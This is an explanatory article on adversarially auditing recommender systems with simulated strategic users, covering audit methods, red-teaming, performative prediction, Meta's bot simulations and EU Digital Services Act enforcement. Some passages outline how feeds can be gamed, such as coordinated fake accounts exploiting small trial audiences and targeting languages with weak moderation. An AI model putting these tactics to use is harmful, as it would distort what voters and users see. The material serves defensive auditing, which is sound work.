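# Adversarial auditing of recommender systems with simulated strategic users

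## Recommender systems, audits and red teams

Adversarial auditing with simulated strategic users is a way of testing a recommender system, the software that selects and orders videos, posts or products for each user of a service. An auditor writes programs that simulate people with their own aims, runs them against the system, and records what they gain and any harm to others. Strategic users are people or accounts that choose their actions partly to influence the recommender. They can be creators or viewers, and they need not be malicious. For example, a shop might time its posts to rank higher, or a viewer might click "Not interested" to clean up a feed. The method has no standard procedure. It combines two older practices, the algorithm audit, which came from social science, and red-teaming, which came from the military.

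### How a recommender chooses

The European Union's Digital Services Act defines a recommender system broadly enough to cover the ordering of search results. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, warn against speaking of "the" algorithm. YouTube, for example, runs separate systems for its homepage, search page, autoplay, the list beside a playing video and its short clips. Each has its own developers and objectives, so an auditor has to specify which product they are testing.

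One such product usually recommends items in three steps. The system first gathers candidates. In a 2019 description quoted by Meßmer and Degeling, YouTube's engineers say that several programs run at once to retrieve a few hundred videos from the whole collection. One program matches the topic of the video on screen, and another looks for videos that people often watch together with it. A model then predicts how likely the user is to click on each candidate, like it, comment on it or watch it for a long time. Finally, the system combines these predictions into one score per item and sorts the items by score. Before these three steps, an automated moderation filter blocks or demotes items that break the platform's rules.

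To compare a user with millions of items, engineers commonly represent both as embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that the system learns from past behaviour, so that a user's list lines up with the lists of items the user tends to respond to. Real embeddings have dozens or hundreds of numbers, and nobody assigns them a meaning. In a simplified example with two numbers, the first stands for cooking and the second for politics. A viewer, Ana, has the embedding (0.9, 0.2), a bread-baking video has (0.8, 0.1), and an election video has (0.1, 0.9). Ana's score for a video is the inner product of their embeddings, which is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second numbers.

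- Baking video: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- Election video: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27

Ana gets the bread. Large systems use this cheap calculation mainly to gather candidates, and leave the finer predictions to a bigger model.

The final score also depends on how heavily the company weights each kind of response. Facebook added emoji reactions to its like button in 2016 and came to weight an emoji five times as heavily as a like. Suppose that out of a hundred readers, ten would like a recipe and one would react to it with an emoji, while four would like an angry post and three would react to it with an emoji. At equal weights, the recipe scores 11 and the angry post 7. If an emoji counts five times as much as a like, the same responses give the recipe 15 and the angry post 19. Critics blamed Facebook's weighting for spreading misinformation and violent content. Facebook eventually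 reversed it, and according to Meßmer and Degeling, users then received less problematic content.

### The feedback loop

All these predictions rest on people's past behaviour, and what the system shows people partly shapes what they do next. This feedback loop works quickly when a user's latest actions change the model's inputs for that user. If Ana watches a run of election videos and her embedding moves to (0.6, 0.6), the baking video scores 0.54 and the election video 0.60, so the election video now ranks first. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) found that watching a topic brought more of it to YouTube's homepage, and that the "Not interested" button removed most of it again. The loop works more slowly when the company retrains its model on the accumulated record of clicks, posts and reports, and Ana's behaviour then shifts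 the recommendations of people who resemble her.

New items have no record, which engineers call the cold start problem. According to Meßmer and Degeling, TikTok first shows a new video to a small number of users, then to more as data come in. This could give anyone able to organise the first few reactions a good deal of influence over how widely the video is shown.

People notice such things, or believe they do. Klug and colleagues, whose work Meßmer and Degeling summarise, interviewed TikTok creators and heard theories about engagement, posting times and the piling up of trending hashtags. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) describes how Booking.com guests noticed that the site seemed to inflate low review scores, submitted varied scores to check, and then changed how they wrote reviews to warn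 others.

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes the clearest early case of an exploit, meaning a course of action that gains its user something by turning the recommender against other users or its stated purpose. In 2012, YouTube let uploaders mark one video as a "response" to another, which presumably made it more likely to be recommended to viewers of the original. A group of women, soon known as the "Reply Girls", made videos with their cleavage in the thumbnail and marked them as responses to topical videos that were drawing large audiences. They earned a share of the advertising revenue. They used the feature as YouTube had built it and broke no law, and viewers who clicked may have been content with the result. But topical videos are often about news and politics, and if the tactic fully succeeded, the recommender would show videos like these to anyone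 interested in politics. Sandvig and colleagues concede that nobody had studied the actual consequences, so this larger harm is their extrapolation.

### Algorithm audits

The term "audit" here comes mainly from research on housing discrimination rather than from accounting. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed field experiments to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In one common design, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under randomly assigned names, such as "Emily" and "Lakisha", and compare the replies. Sandvig and colleagues adapted the idea to internet platforms. They noted that a housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered individually, whereas an algorithm audit usually targets one company, and auditors can expect organised opposition from it.

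Liu and colleagues use a working definition from Metaxa and colleagues, who describe an audit as repeatedly and systematically querying an algorithm and observing its outputs to infer how it works internally. Panigutti and colleagues note that the term has expanded well beyond discrimination. Sandvig and colleagues originally listed five designs: reading the code, asking users about their normal activity or collecting records of it, scraping, using sock puppets, and hiring or enlisting people as testers. Later lists regroup these and add experiments platforms run on themselves.

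A recommender's behaviour depends on both its code and its data, and the data change every day. Code review therefore does not settle much on its own, though it looks like the most direct way to audit a recommender. US regulators set a precedent for disclosure in 1984, when they made airline reservation systems disclose their ranking criteria because American Airlines had tilted its SABRE system towards its own flights. But when Reddit published most of its ranking code, expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did, and some ended up feeding data into it to see what came out.

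In a scraping audit, a script requests pages and saves the results. A journalist at *The Atlantic* worked through Netflix's web addresses this way in 2014 and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. Scraping works well for studying public content but poorly for studying what a particular user sees. Auditors study the latter with sock puppets, which are accounts that a researcher controls on a real platform to observe what it shows them. The researcher can change one behaviour at a time and compare the results. However, the method relies on assumptions about how people behave, and most platforms forbid such accounts in their terms of service.

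Data donated by users avoid assumptions about how users behave, because real people hand over a record of what they saw, but the people who volunteer may not be representative. The donation project DataSkop, which gathered YouTube recommendations around the 2021 German federal election, recruited through public channels and got a sample biased towards the people those channels reached. Sandvig and colleagues preferred paid or volunteer testers who follow a script, partly because of a legal distinction they found absurd. As they read US law in 2014, researchers risked prosecution if they used a program to imitate a user, but probably not if they hired a person to follow the program's steps.

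Only platforms can randomly assign millions of real users to different versions of the system. Twitter kept a control group out of the personalised timeline it introduced in 2016, and its researchers published a comparison of the two groups in 2021. AlgorithmWatch, in *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022), reports that the algorithm favoured right-wing parties in six of the seven countries studied, all except Germany. The experiment did not show why. AlgorithmWatch concludes that companies often carry out the best audits, but that few are credible enough for anyone to take the results seriously.

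Sandvig and colleagues asked how much false activity an auditor can inject through sock puppets before the algorithm shifts. They left the question open but hoped to stay below that amount. A simulated strategic user often has to exceed it, because real strategic users are trying to shift the algorithm.

### Red teams

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) traces red-teaming to the military practice of having some of one's own forces play the enemy in war games, with red standing for the Soviet Union. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the practice took shape in the United States during the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the government. The activity is older than its name, and *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a Defense Science Board review for the US Department of Defense, counts the US Naval War College's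 war games of 1923 to 1935 among its forerunners. Those games showed that aircraft carriers could operate independently of battleships.

The same review gives an example of red teaming done badly. In May 1942 the Japanese navy played through its plan for the battle of Midway. The presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, set aside the umpires' rulings when they hurt the Japanese side. When someone asked how the carrier force would react to enemy carriers on its flank, the answer was vague. Nobody prepared for that possibility, which then occurred at Midway. A platform makes a similar mistake if it dismisses a simulated spammer's success as unrealistic without checking. The Defense Science Board also describes red teams that fail because they give the adversary their own habits of thought. Engineers can easily do this when they write simulated creators.

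By 2003 the board already counted attacks on computer systems among a red team's jobs. The *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since defined the term formally, as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" in order to improve an organisation's defences. In artificial intelligence the term is used more loosely, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes its meaning there as still fuzzy. For recommenders the security sense is enough, so a red team here is a group with permission to act as an adversary in order to find weaknesses before a real one does. Security practice also supplies the threat model, a written statement of who might exploit a system, what they want, know and can do, and what resources an attack would take.

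### Two meanings of "adversarial audit"

In much of the auditing literature, an "adversarial audit" need not involve strategic users. The *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023), by the auditing organisation Eticas, uses the term for an audit by an outside party without the developer's cooperation, and Panigutti and colleagues record the same usage. In this sense, the auditor is the company's adversary. Such an audit can begin only once the system is in use, because an outsider can observe nothing earlier, and Eticas does not claim that it yields a conclusive assessment of the whole system.

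The phrase can also mean an audit in which the simulated users are the adversaries, pursuing goals that may conflict with the recommender's purpose or with other users' interests. In 2021 reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* built hundreds of automated TikTok accounts and had them linger on chosen subjects, such as sadness. Eticas would call that adversarial because the reporters worked from outside the company, but the accounts only watched videos and had nothing to gain. When a platform's own staff run simulated spammers on an internal copy of the ranking system, the simulated users are adversaries even though the company cooperates fully. From here on, "adversarial audit" means an audit with adversarial users, with or without the company's consent. Consent still affects the work a good deal, because an auditor who has it may see internal scores and start before launch.

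Suppose a video app plans to give predicted comments more weight in its feed. Creators will learn from their view counts which videos the feed promotes, and some will post whatever provokes comments. A finding about YouTube's comment section by Munn and colleagues, reported by Panigutti and colleagues, supports this expectation. The section puts the most engaged-with comments at the top, which encourages provocative comments that then draw still more replies. To test the change before launch, an auditor sets up a copy of the ranking and a thousand simulated creators. Each creator can post either a useful how-to clip, which draws one comment per hundred views, or a confident falsehood, which draws six from people correcting it. After every round, each creator moves towards whichever kind earned more views. The auditor runs the same creators under the old and new weights, then compares the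 falsehoods' share of the feed after twenty rounds and the number of videos the simulated viewers watch to the end. If falsehoods take up much more of the feed only under the new weights, the company can lower the weight on comments, or stop counting corrections as a sign of interest, and run the simulation again.

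## How testing user behaviour differs from testing the model

In the video app's case, the ranking model could be accurate. It predicts that confident falsehoods will draw comments, and they do. An engineer who compared its predictions with the actual comments would find no fault, before or after the creators changed what they posted. The damage comes from how the creators respond, and data recorded before they respond cannot show it.

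### Fixed data and data that respond

Let f be the recommender's model and D a dataset in which each record holds a user, a video and what the user did with the video. A loss function scores how bad the outcome was in each record, and R(f; D), the risk of f on D, is the average loss. A model test estimates R(f; D), where D does not depend on f. A behavioural test estimates R(f; D(f)), where D(f) is the data that would come in once people had responded to f.

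This formulation follows *Performative Prediction* (2020), an early formal treatment of predictions that change the thing they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives credit scoring as an example. A lender predicts risk from customers' financial details, customers change those details to look safer, and the predictions stop working.

A recommender can do harm while its predictions stay correct. Suppose 10% of the videos an app shows are clickbait, and users' satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, averages 0.8 with honest videos and 0.3 with clickbait. Creators notice that clickbait gets more views, and its share rises to 50%. Average satisfaction then falls from 0.75 to 0.55, even if the model still predicts satisfaction correctly for both kinds of video.

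- Before creators adapt: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75
- After they adapt: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

Suppose also that users click on 5% of the honest videos they see and 10% of the clickbait, and that the model predicts exactly those rates. An auditor who only compares predicted click rates with actual ones finds no error before or after the creators adapt. If the loss is instead dissatisfaction (1 minus satisfaction), the risk rises from 0.25 to 0.45 when they adapt, so an auditor needs the right loss as well as the right data.

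*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) splits the risk after deployment into the risk under current conditions plus the change that deployment causes. Here the risk after deployment is 0.45, of which 0.25 is the risk under current conditions and 0.20 is the change. A model test measures only the 0.25. The change can be negative, because a platform can lower its measured risk by steering users towards behaviour that suits its objectives. If a company judged its recommender by prediction error alone, the recommender could score better because its users had become more predictable.

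Logged data reflect the recommender g that was running when people clicked. When engineers replay those logs through a new model f, they estimate R(f; D(g)), which *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls the decoupled performative risk. Before a launch, the useful comparison is between R(f; D(f)) and R(g; D(g)), which measure each recommender on people who have adapted to it.

Frequent retraining does not solve this problem. The same paper calls a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data its deployment produces would give the same model. The clickbait app can be stable in this sense because its predictions are right. Retraining it then changes nothing, and satisfaction stays at 0.55.

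Nobody can collect D(f) before launch, so the auditor has to estimate it, for example with simulated users. In the example, satisfaction falls by 0.05 for every ten percentage points of clickbait. A survey can measure how satisfied people are with each kind of video today, but the simulation has to estimate how much clickbait creators would end up making, which game theorists study with models of creators competing for exposure. If the true share were 20% instead of 50%, satisfaction would fall only to 0.70, and the company might reasonably accept that in exchange for some other benefit.

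### What model tests cover

The most common model test measures accuracy on logged data. Engineers hold back the latest week of clicks, have the model rank the videos available that week, and check how high it placed the ones people chose. A common score is nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant items are near the top. This test catches a stale model or a broken data feed, but it provides little information about videos the old system never showed anyone, and it doesn't measure how users adapt to the recommender.

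Engineers can also test a model's robustness by rewording a title, swapping a thumbnail or adding twenty fake clicks to a video's record, then measuring how far the video's score moves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains why testers with access to a model's internals often do this better. They can calculate which small change in the input would move the output most, while outsiders have to search by trial and error. Either way, the result is a list of changes a creator could make. It doesn't show whether any creator would think them worth the effort, or what the feed would look like if ten thousand creators made them at once.

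Inspection covers the code and the weights. "Weights" can mean the numbers a neural network has learned, which are hard to interpret, or the multipliers a company puts on predicted responses, such as Facebook's factor of five for emoji reactions. An inspector can read the multipliers directly, and in the video app would see that comments count heavily and that the score treats a correction the same as praise. That would be a good reason to worry, but the inspector couldn't tell from the formula how many creators will exploit it.

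### Facebook's Web-Enabled Simulation

Facebook, now Meta, tried to include user behaviour in its tests. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020), written by Facebook staff, describes Web-Enabled Simulation, which simulates a community of users on a platform's real software instead of on a simplified model of it. Facebook's system, WW, runs on the company's infrastructure of several hundred million lines of code.

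The simulated users are bots with test accounts. When one bot sends another a friend request or a message, it goes through the same back-end code as a real person's would. The bots call the company's internal software libraries directly instead of loading pages and tapping buttons. Privacy rules keep the bots away from real users. Bots that only read can look at real data because they change nothing, but engineers generate large synthetic social networks for bots that post or make friends. The engineers also have to keep the bots' activity out of the company's statistics and prevent it from crashing the live service.

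A separate layer between the bots and the platform, called the "mechanism", determines what a bot can do and see. Engineers can use it to slow a bot down, hide things from it or offer it a feature that does not exist yet. To test a new privacy restriction, they change the mechanism instead of the platform's code. This avoids rebuilding the software, which can take hours.

Ahlgren and colleagues illustrate the method with scams, which take at least two bots to simulate. The scammer bot learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, in this case based on how well it finds suitable targets. The target bots follow fixed rules that imitate how likely victims behave. Meanwhile, a search program varies the mechanism's settings and scores each setting by how much it impedes the scammer. Because chance affects each run, the engineers run many copies at once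 and average the results.

They call this search automated mechanism design. A good setting must also leave ordinary users mostly undisturbed, or the search could stop scams by blocking everyone's messages. The search might produce a rule that hides likely victims from scammers, which could work even if the company couldn't tell which accounts were scammers.

For an auditor, the weak point of this design is that the targets do not learn. The simulation therefore cannot show victims becoming warier, and the scammer's success depends on rules that engineers wrote. Ahlgren and colleagues acknowledge that a defence the search has tuned against one known attack may help only briefly, so they propose letting the scammers learn counter-strategies while the mechanism changes. In 2020 this was still a research plan. They withhold the details of how they impede scammers as too sensitive and give no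 figures for how well any defence worked.

Bots do not need to be lifelike for every purpose. On Messenger, Facebook's chat app, a community of bots that regularly messaged one another was enough to reveal some faults, which caused the number of messages to drop. According to the *Report on the Workshop on Simulations for Information Access* (2024), panellists said that even simple user models are often enough for security checks that fill a platform with fake users. Simulating scams is harder, because both the scammer and the people who respond have to be reasonably realistic.

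### Social testing

Software engineers test at several levels. A unit test checks one small piece of code, and a system test follows a user through the whole product. System tests usually keep test users apart, because contact between them makes the results erratic. Ahlgren and colleagues propose a level above these, social testing, which tests how users interact. A social test can report a percentage instead of the pass or fail of an ordinary test. For example, it might show that messages fell by 8% after a code change that had passed every other check.

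To show the need for testing user behaviour, Ahlgren and colleagues analysed the bugs with the greatest impact on the live platform. They estimate that as much as 25% were social, and that at least 10% of those had a usable automatic check for telling right behaviour from wrong. Multiplying the two figures gives 2.5% of the highest-impact bugs, a modest share for a simulation to catch unaided. The paper doesn't give the number of bugs behind these percentages, so readers cannot check them. A social bug also need not involve strategy. For example, a fault that stops messages from arriving harms a community of users without anyone exploiting it.

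This account comes entirely from the company that built the system, and it dates from an early stage of the project. The paper says Facebook was already using WW to get better at detecting bad actors, but Meta's July 2020 post, *A Facebook-scale simulator to detect harmful behaviors*, described the project as being in "a research-only stage". The post describes how bots try to buy guns or drugs on the simulated Facebook, and how engineers test safeguards against them before deploying any on the real one.

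### What became of the system

Later papers from the company show WW in regular use, mostly for narrower jobs. One obstacle was that nobody knows the correct outcome of a simulated community. *Testing Web Enabled Simulation at Scale Using Metamorphic Testing* (Harman, Ahlgren and colleagues, 2021) describes checking relations between runs instead. An engineer may not know how many messages a thousand bots should send, but can be fairly sure that adding another thousand should not reduce the total. About half of the online tests were flaky, meaning they could pass one time and fail the next with no change to the code. Running the simulation offline reduced this to zero. Variation between runs is also a problem for an auditor comparing two rankings, because a difference in harm means little if two runs of the same ranking differ by as much.

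In *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023), Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues used WW to test how Meta's platforms handle reports from users. One bot publishes a post, another reports it under a label such as "hate speech", and a third plays the human reviewer. The test passes if the platform takes the same action as in a matching real case, such as deleting the post. The tool generated 2,464 candidate tests from over 3 million logged data points and kept the 39 most dependable, which passed 99.84% of the time. The candidate tests raised average coverage of one part of the safety system from 3.5% with handwritten tests to 24.1%.

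The results are useful, but the tool treats the reviewers' decisions as correct. If a group of users once got an innocent post removed by reporting it together, the tool could use that removal as the correct outcome. It tests whether reporting still works as it did before, so it may miss an exploit that already existed.

By August 2023, Meta also had a "Test Universe" of over 80,000 simulated users who posted and commented every day, and about 21,000 employees had taken over an account there to try out features by hand. *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues, 2024) compared automated tests using accounts that had built up a history with tests using blank accounts. Over ten successive versions of five apps, the tests using accounts with a history found 560 crashes, and those using blank accounts found 260. The study deliberately counted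 only failures that would be wrong under any circumstances. Settings control how often the simulated users post or reply, but these users gain nothing from doing so.

This is good evidence that simulated communities find software faults. It does not show whether a defence that stopped simulated scammers also stopped real ones, which is what the 2020 paper promised. In 2021, *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins*, another paper about WW, still treated verifying and validating the simulation's outcomes as a research challenge.

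Work elsewhere has moved towards language models. *Breaking Single-Tester Limits* (2025) uses several language-model agents to test features that need more than one user, and *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) reports twelve industry cases with simulated personas. The latter claims only "directional evidence" to guide further study, which seems about right because nobody has checked the personas against real behaviour.

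### The argument over looking inside

Facebook's engineers started from the platform as a whole, whereas red-teaming of AI has mostly started from the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that current efforts search single generative models for flaws and neglect how models, users and their surroundings interact. It proposes "macro-level" red-teaming of the whole system, from the first idea to its retirement, alongside "micro-level" red-teaming of the model. At the design stage, for instance, it recommends that a red team explore how people might game the system. It also recommends looking beyond immediate outputs to second-order effects such as shifts in user behaviour.

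The paper argues from security practice and systems theory. It does not count how many problems each level of testing finds, and it notes that cybersecurity methods may not carry over to AI. It is about generative AI, but its criticism fits recommenders at least as well, because a recommender's output continually depends on other people's behaviour, whereas a chatbot's answer to one person does not usually depend on what someone else typed that morning.

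Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access lets auditors inspect the model's weights and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access adds code, training data, documents and the company's own test results. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so queries can show that a failure exists but cannot rule one out without further assumptions. A company that knows the test cases can also adjust its system to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

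Their most telling point for recommenders is that internal access helps an auditor find the cause of a problem. Suppose falsehoods fill the video app's feed. The ranking may give comments too much weight, the program that gathers candidates may favour videos with long comment threads, or the moderation filter may have stopped working. These faults look much the same from outside. An auditor who can see the internal scores can tell which part pushed the videos up, and one who can run the parts separately can confirm it.

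In *Socialz*, Zanartu, Treude and Wagner (2023) simulated users on GitLab, a platform where programmers share and discuss code. They recorded 6,907 errors, and 40.16% of them were beyond their debugging skills. They had access to the code, since GitLab publishes it for the edition they tested, but they evidently also needed the knowledge of the people who wrote it. Casper and colleagues count such technical help from developers as a form of access too. Facebook paid for part of the work on Socialz, according to the University of Adelaide's *Facebook funds project to fix integrity and privacy issues* (2021), so it was not a fully independent check on Facebook's approach.

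*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because outputs are evidence about the actual system, whatever kind of model it uses. Black-box access also carries less risk than stronger access, and the paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest interfaces that run an auditor's analysis without handing over the model, secure rooms on the company's premises, and confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. The disagreement is mainly about how much access to ask for beyond queries, and Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument when the auditor wants to trace a cause.

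How much access an auditor has is separate from whether the test lets people adapt. WW tested behaviour with almost complete inside access, while an outsider who uploads the same video under two titles and compares the rankings is testing the model with almost none. Even complete access to weights, code and logs does not supply D(f), because the logs record how people responded to earlier recommenders. The logs can still help a great deal. If the company changed its ranking two years ago, they show how quickly creators adapted, and an auditor can use that to make the simulated creators more realistic.

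### Choosing and combining the tests

Testing the model alone is often enough when users have no reason to change their behaviour in response to it. If engineers retrain a model on last month's clicks and keep its objectives the same, its accuracy on fresh logs will show much of what could go wrong. A model test is also often enough to check whether a filter catches a known banned video.

A behavioural test is worth running when a change, such as new weights, a new button or a new way for creators to earn money, alters which behaviour is rewarded. YouTube's "response" feature was such a change. A check on prediction accuracy might well have missed the Reply Girls, since viewers did click on their videos. But nobody could simulate a community for every update. Ahlgren and colleagues say WW requires more computation than any of their other forms of testing, and Facebook's developers were making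 over 100,000 code changes a week.

Instead of a simulation, a company could run an A/B test, which shows the new ranking to a random sample of real users. This works well for measuring viewers' immediate reactions. But if only 1% of viewers get the new ranking, creators still get nearly all their views under the old one and have little reason to change. One panellist at the 2024 workshop had found that simulators were sometimes more accurate than A/B tests, judging by figures from the live system. This evidence is anecdotal, but a test too small for creators to notice could produce such a result.

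The tests are most useful in combination. Suppose the clickbait app's engineers are considering giving predicted clicks more weight. They reword the titles of honest videos and find that a teasing title doubles the predicted clicks. This gives the simulated creators a realistic action and a payoff for it. The simulation estimates that half the feed will become clickbait, and from that share the engineers use the survey figures to estimate that satisfaction will fall from 0.75 to 0.55. Conversely, if the simulated creators find a trick that nobody had thought of, the engineers can test it on the real model to see whether it works there or only exploits a flaw in the simulation.

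Next, an engineer reads the scoring code and finds that a video's score doesn't drop when viewers click and leave after three seconds. The company adds a penalty for these early exits and uses logged data to check that the model can predict them. Then it runs the simulated creators again, because some of them will now look for ways to keep disappointed viewers waiting longer than three seconds.

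## Setting the scope and writing the threat model

A simulation can include only a few kinds of user, so an auditor has to choose them before writing any code. For the largest platforms in the European Union, the law partly determines this choice.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on very large online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services, such as harm to elections or users' mental well-being. Article 34(2), as reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, lists factors they must consider, starting with the design of their recommender systems. They must also analyse how these risks depend on "intentional manipulation of their service, including by inauthentic use or automated exploitation".

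Fake accounts and bots clearly fall under this wording. It is less clear whether a creator who posts provocative clips to collect comments is manipulating the service, since the creator uses a real account and may break no rule. An auditor can include that creator anyway, because the recommender's design is a separate factor. Article 34(2) doesn't require a simulation, so a company could do the whole analysis on paper.

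Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks they find. Under the Act's final text (Council of the European Union, 2022), a company's compliance officers must ensure that its measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". An auditor can use simulated users who adapt to each measure to test whether it is effective.

Article 37 also requires the company to undergo an independent audit every year, as a later document from the Council of the European Union explains. In early 2023 Meßmer and Degeling complained that the Act gave no concrete guidelines for such audits. They warned of "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to legitimise what they already do. The Commission has since adopted rules for auditors, which define audit evidence broadly enough to include tests, alongside documents, databases and interviews. Simulation results could therefore count as evidence, although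 the definition doesn't require anyone to run a simulation.

Within three months of receiving the audit report, the company must publish it with the risk assessment and the measures taken. It may remove passages that would expose significant security weaknesses if it gives regulators the full version and the reasons for each removal. A description of how to manipulate the recommender would clearly be eligible for removal, so an outside auditor may not see the most useful pages.

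Researchers who study systemic risks can also get access to the platform's public data under Article 40(12), in real time where technically possible. "Vetted researchers" can request more, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides who qualifies. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA* (2025) describes a new portal for these applications, along with vetting tools that the national regulators share. Access to data does not by itself give permission to run test accounts on the live service, which raises separate legal questions.

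The list of platforms with these duties is still growing. The European Commission added Reddit in August 2026, according to its enforcement record of 6 November 2026. By then it had fined X, Temu and AliExpress between €120 million and €550 million each under the Act. In January 2026 it opened an investigation that covers X's recommender systems.

### TikTok and the Romanian election

The Commission's main case about manipulation of a recommender began in Romania. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election. The constitutional court annulled the result on 6 December. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) reports that the judges were unanimous and relied partly on intelligence findings about Russian influence operations. *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* (Dumitrescu) says the Romanian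 authorities sent the Commission documents describing massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok, amplified by bots.

On 5 December the European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data on risks to elections, and on 17 December it opened formal proceedings. According to the Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the proceedings cover the risk that someone manipulates the recommender through coordinated fake activity or automation, and TikTok's policy on political advertising and paid political content. The Commission is also examining whether TikTok dealt with risks specific to a country's region and language.

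The Commission suspects TikTok of breaching Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1), which concern how TikTok assessed and reduced its risks. It could therefore establish a breach without proving that bots changed the election result. An auditor can similarly study exposure without measuring its effect on the result. A team with a copy of the recommender could run the same election feed with and without a simulated network of fake accounts, then compare how much exposure each candidate gets, even though nobody can rerun the Romanian election without TikTok.

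TikTok's own figures make the fake-account operator a realistic actor to simulate. Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok după alegerile din România* summarises an April 2025 report in which TikTok said it had removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians in 2024, as well as more than 5,500 pieces of election content since late October of that year. The figures don't show how much exposure the networks gained before TikTok removed them, or how much of that exposure came from the recommender.

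Almost two years later the case is still open. Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said in October 2026 that every further election in Europe now adds evidence to it. TikTok risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Act sets no deadline for such investigations, and obstruction doesn't seem to explain the delay. Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU’s probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026) reports that Regnier called the company "extremely cooperative" in February.

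Meanwhile the Commission has issued preliminary findings against TikTok on other matters. The May 2025 finding concerned TikTok's advertisement repository, and the Commission tested the company's tools as part of that investigation (Lacourt, 2025, *European Commission preliminarily findings*). On 6 November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission objected to the recommender itself for creating "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them.

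This finding affects how thorough a risk assessment has to be, although it involves no manipulation by outsiders. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that TikTok had identified some of the issues in its own assessments. The Commission complained that TikTok had neither analysed them properly nor set up suitable safeguards. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* lists regular testing of the algorithm among the changes the Commission suggests. If the finding stands, a company will have to do more than identify a risk.

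### Turning a risk into a scenario

Meßmer and Degeling propose an audit in four steps: planning, defining scenarios, measuring and evaluating. During planning, the auditor studies the platform and decides who should take part, which may include developers, lawyers and representatives of the people affected. The auditor then breaks each risk down into scenarios, because a category like "risk to elections" is too vague to test. A scenario specifies who is harmed, how, which part of the platform is involved and what wider effect could follow. In their example, the timeline shows a young adult in a personal crisis too much content about self-harm, which could add to a mental health crisis among young adults.

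One risk usually leads to several scenarios, so the auditor has to choose among them. The auditor then devises more than one way to measure each chosen scenario and picks the best. The final report should let someone else repeat the audit. If auditors keep the same scenarios, they can compare two platforms, or one platform before and after a fix.

Suppose that the video app plans to introduce its comment-heavy ranking in Romania shortly before an election. The app gives each new clip a trial with 500 viewers. If the clip collects at least 50 comments, the app shows it to 20,000 more people. An auditor could write this scenario:

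- **Affected people:** first-time voters who get their news from the app
- **Harm:** the feed shows one candidate's clips far more often than real viewers' interest would bring about
- **Part of the platform:** the trial of new clips
- **Wider effect:** voters overestimate the candidate's support

The choice of country matters because a moderation filter may work well in English and badly in Romanian. The Act requires very large platforms to publish the number of moderators they have for each official EU language and the accuracy of their automated moderation in each. Both auditors and attackers can use these reports to pick the language with the weakest protection.

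### Filling in the fields

The scenario doesn't yet include anyone who would cause the harm. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends defining the threat model as specifically as possible and keeping to it closely. For a recommender, a threat model with seven fields covers most of what the simulation needs.

The first field lists what the audit should protect. In the Romanian scenario, this is voters' ability to judge how much support each candidate has. A company might add its own reputation or advertising income, but if it lists only those, the audit will miss any harm that doesn't cost the company money.

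The next part of the threat model describes the actor. Sinha and colleagues recommend building profiles of attackers from intelligence about real ones and from the system's own records, and updating the profiles often. The video app's staff could start with accounts they have already removed and note how old the accounts were, how many acted together and how quickly new ones replaced them. These records are biased, however, because they cover only the operators who got caught.

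The actor's goal should be something the simulation can count, such as "get ten clips about the candidate through the trial before polling day", because a program can't act on a goal as vague as "influence the election".

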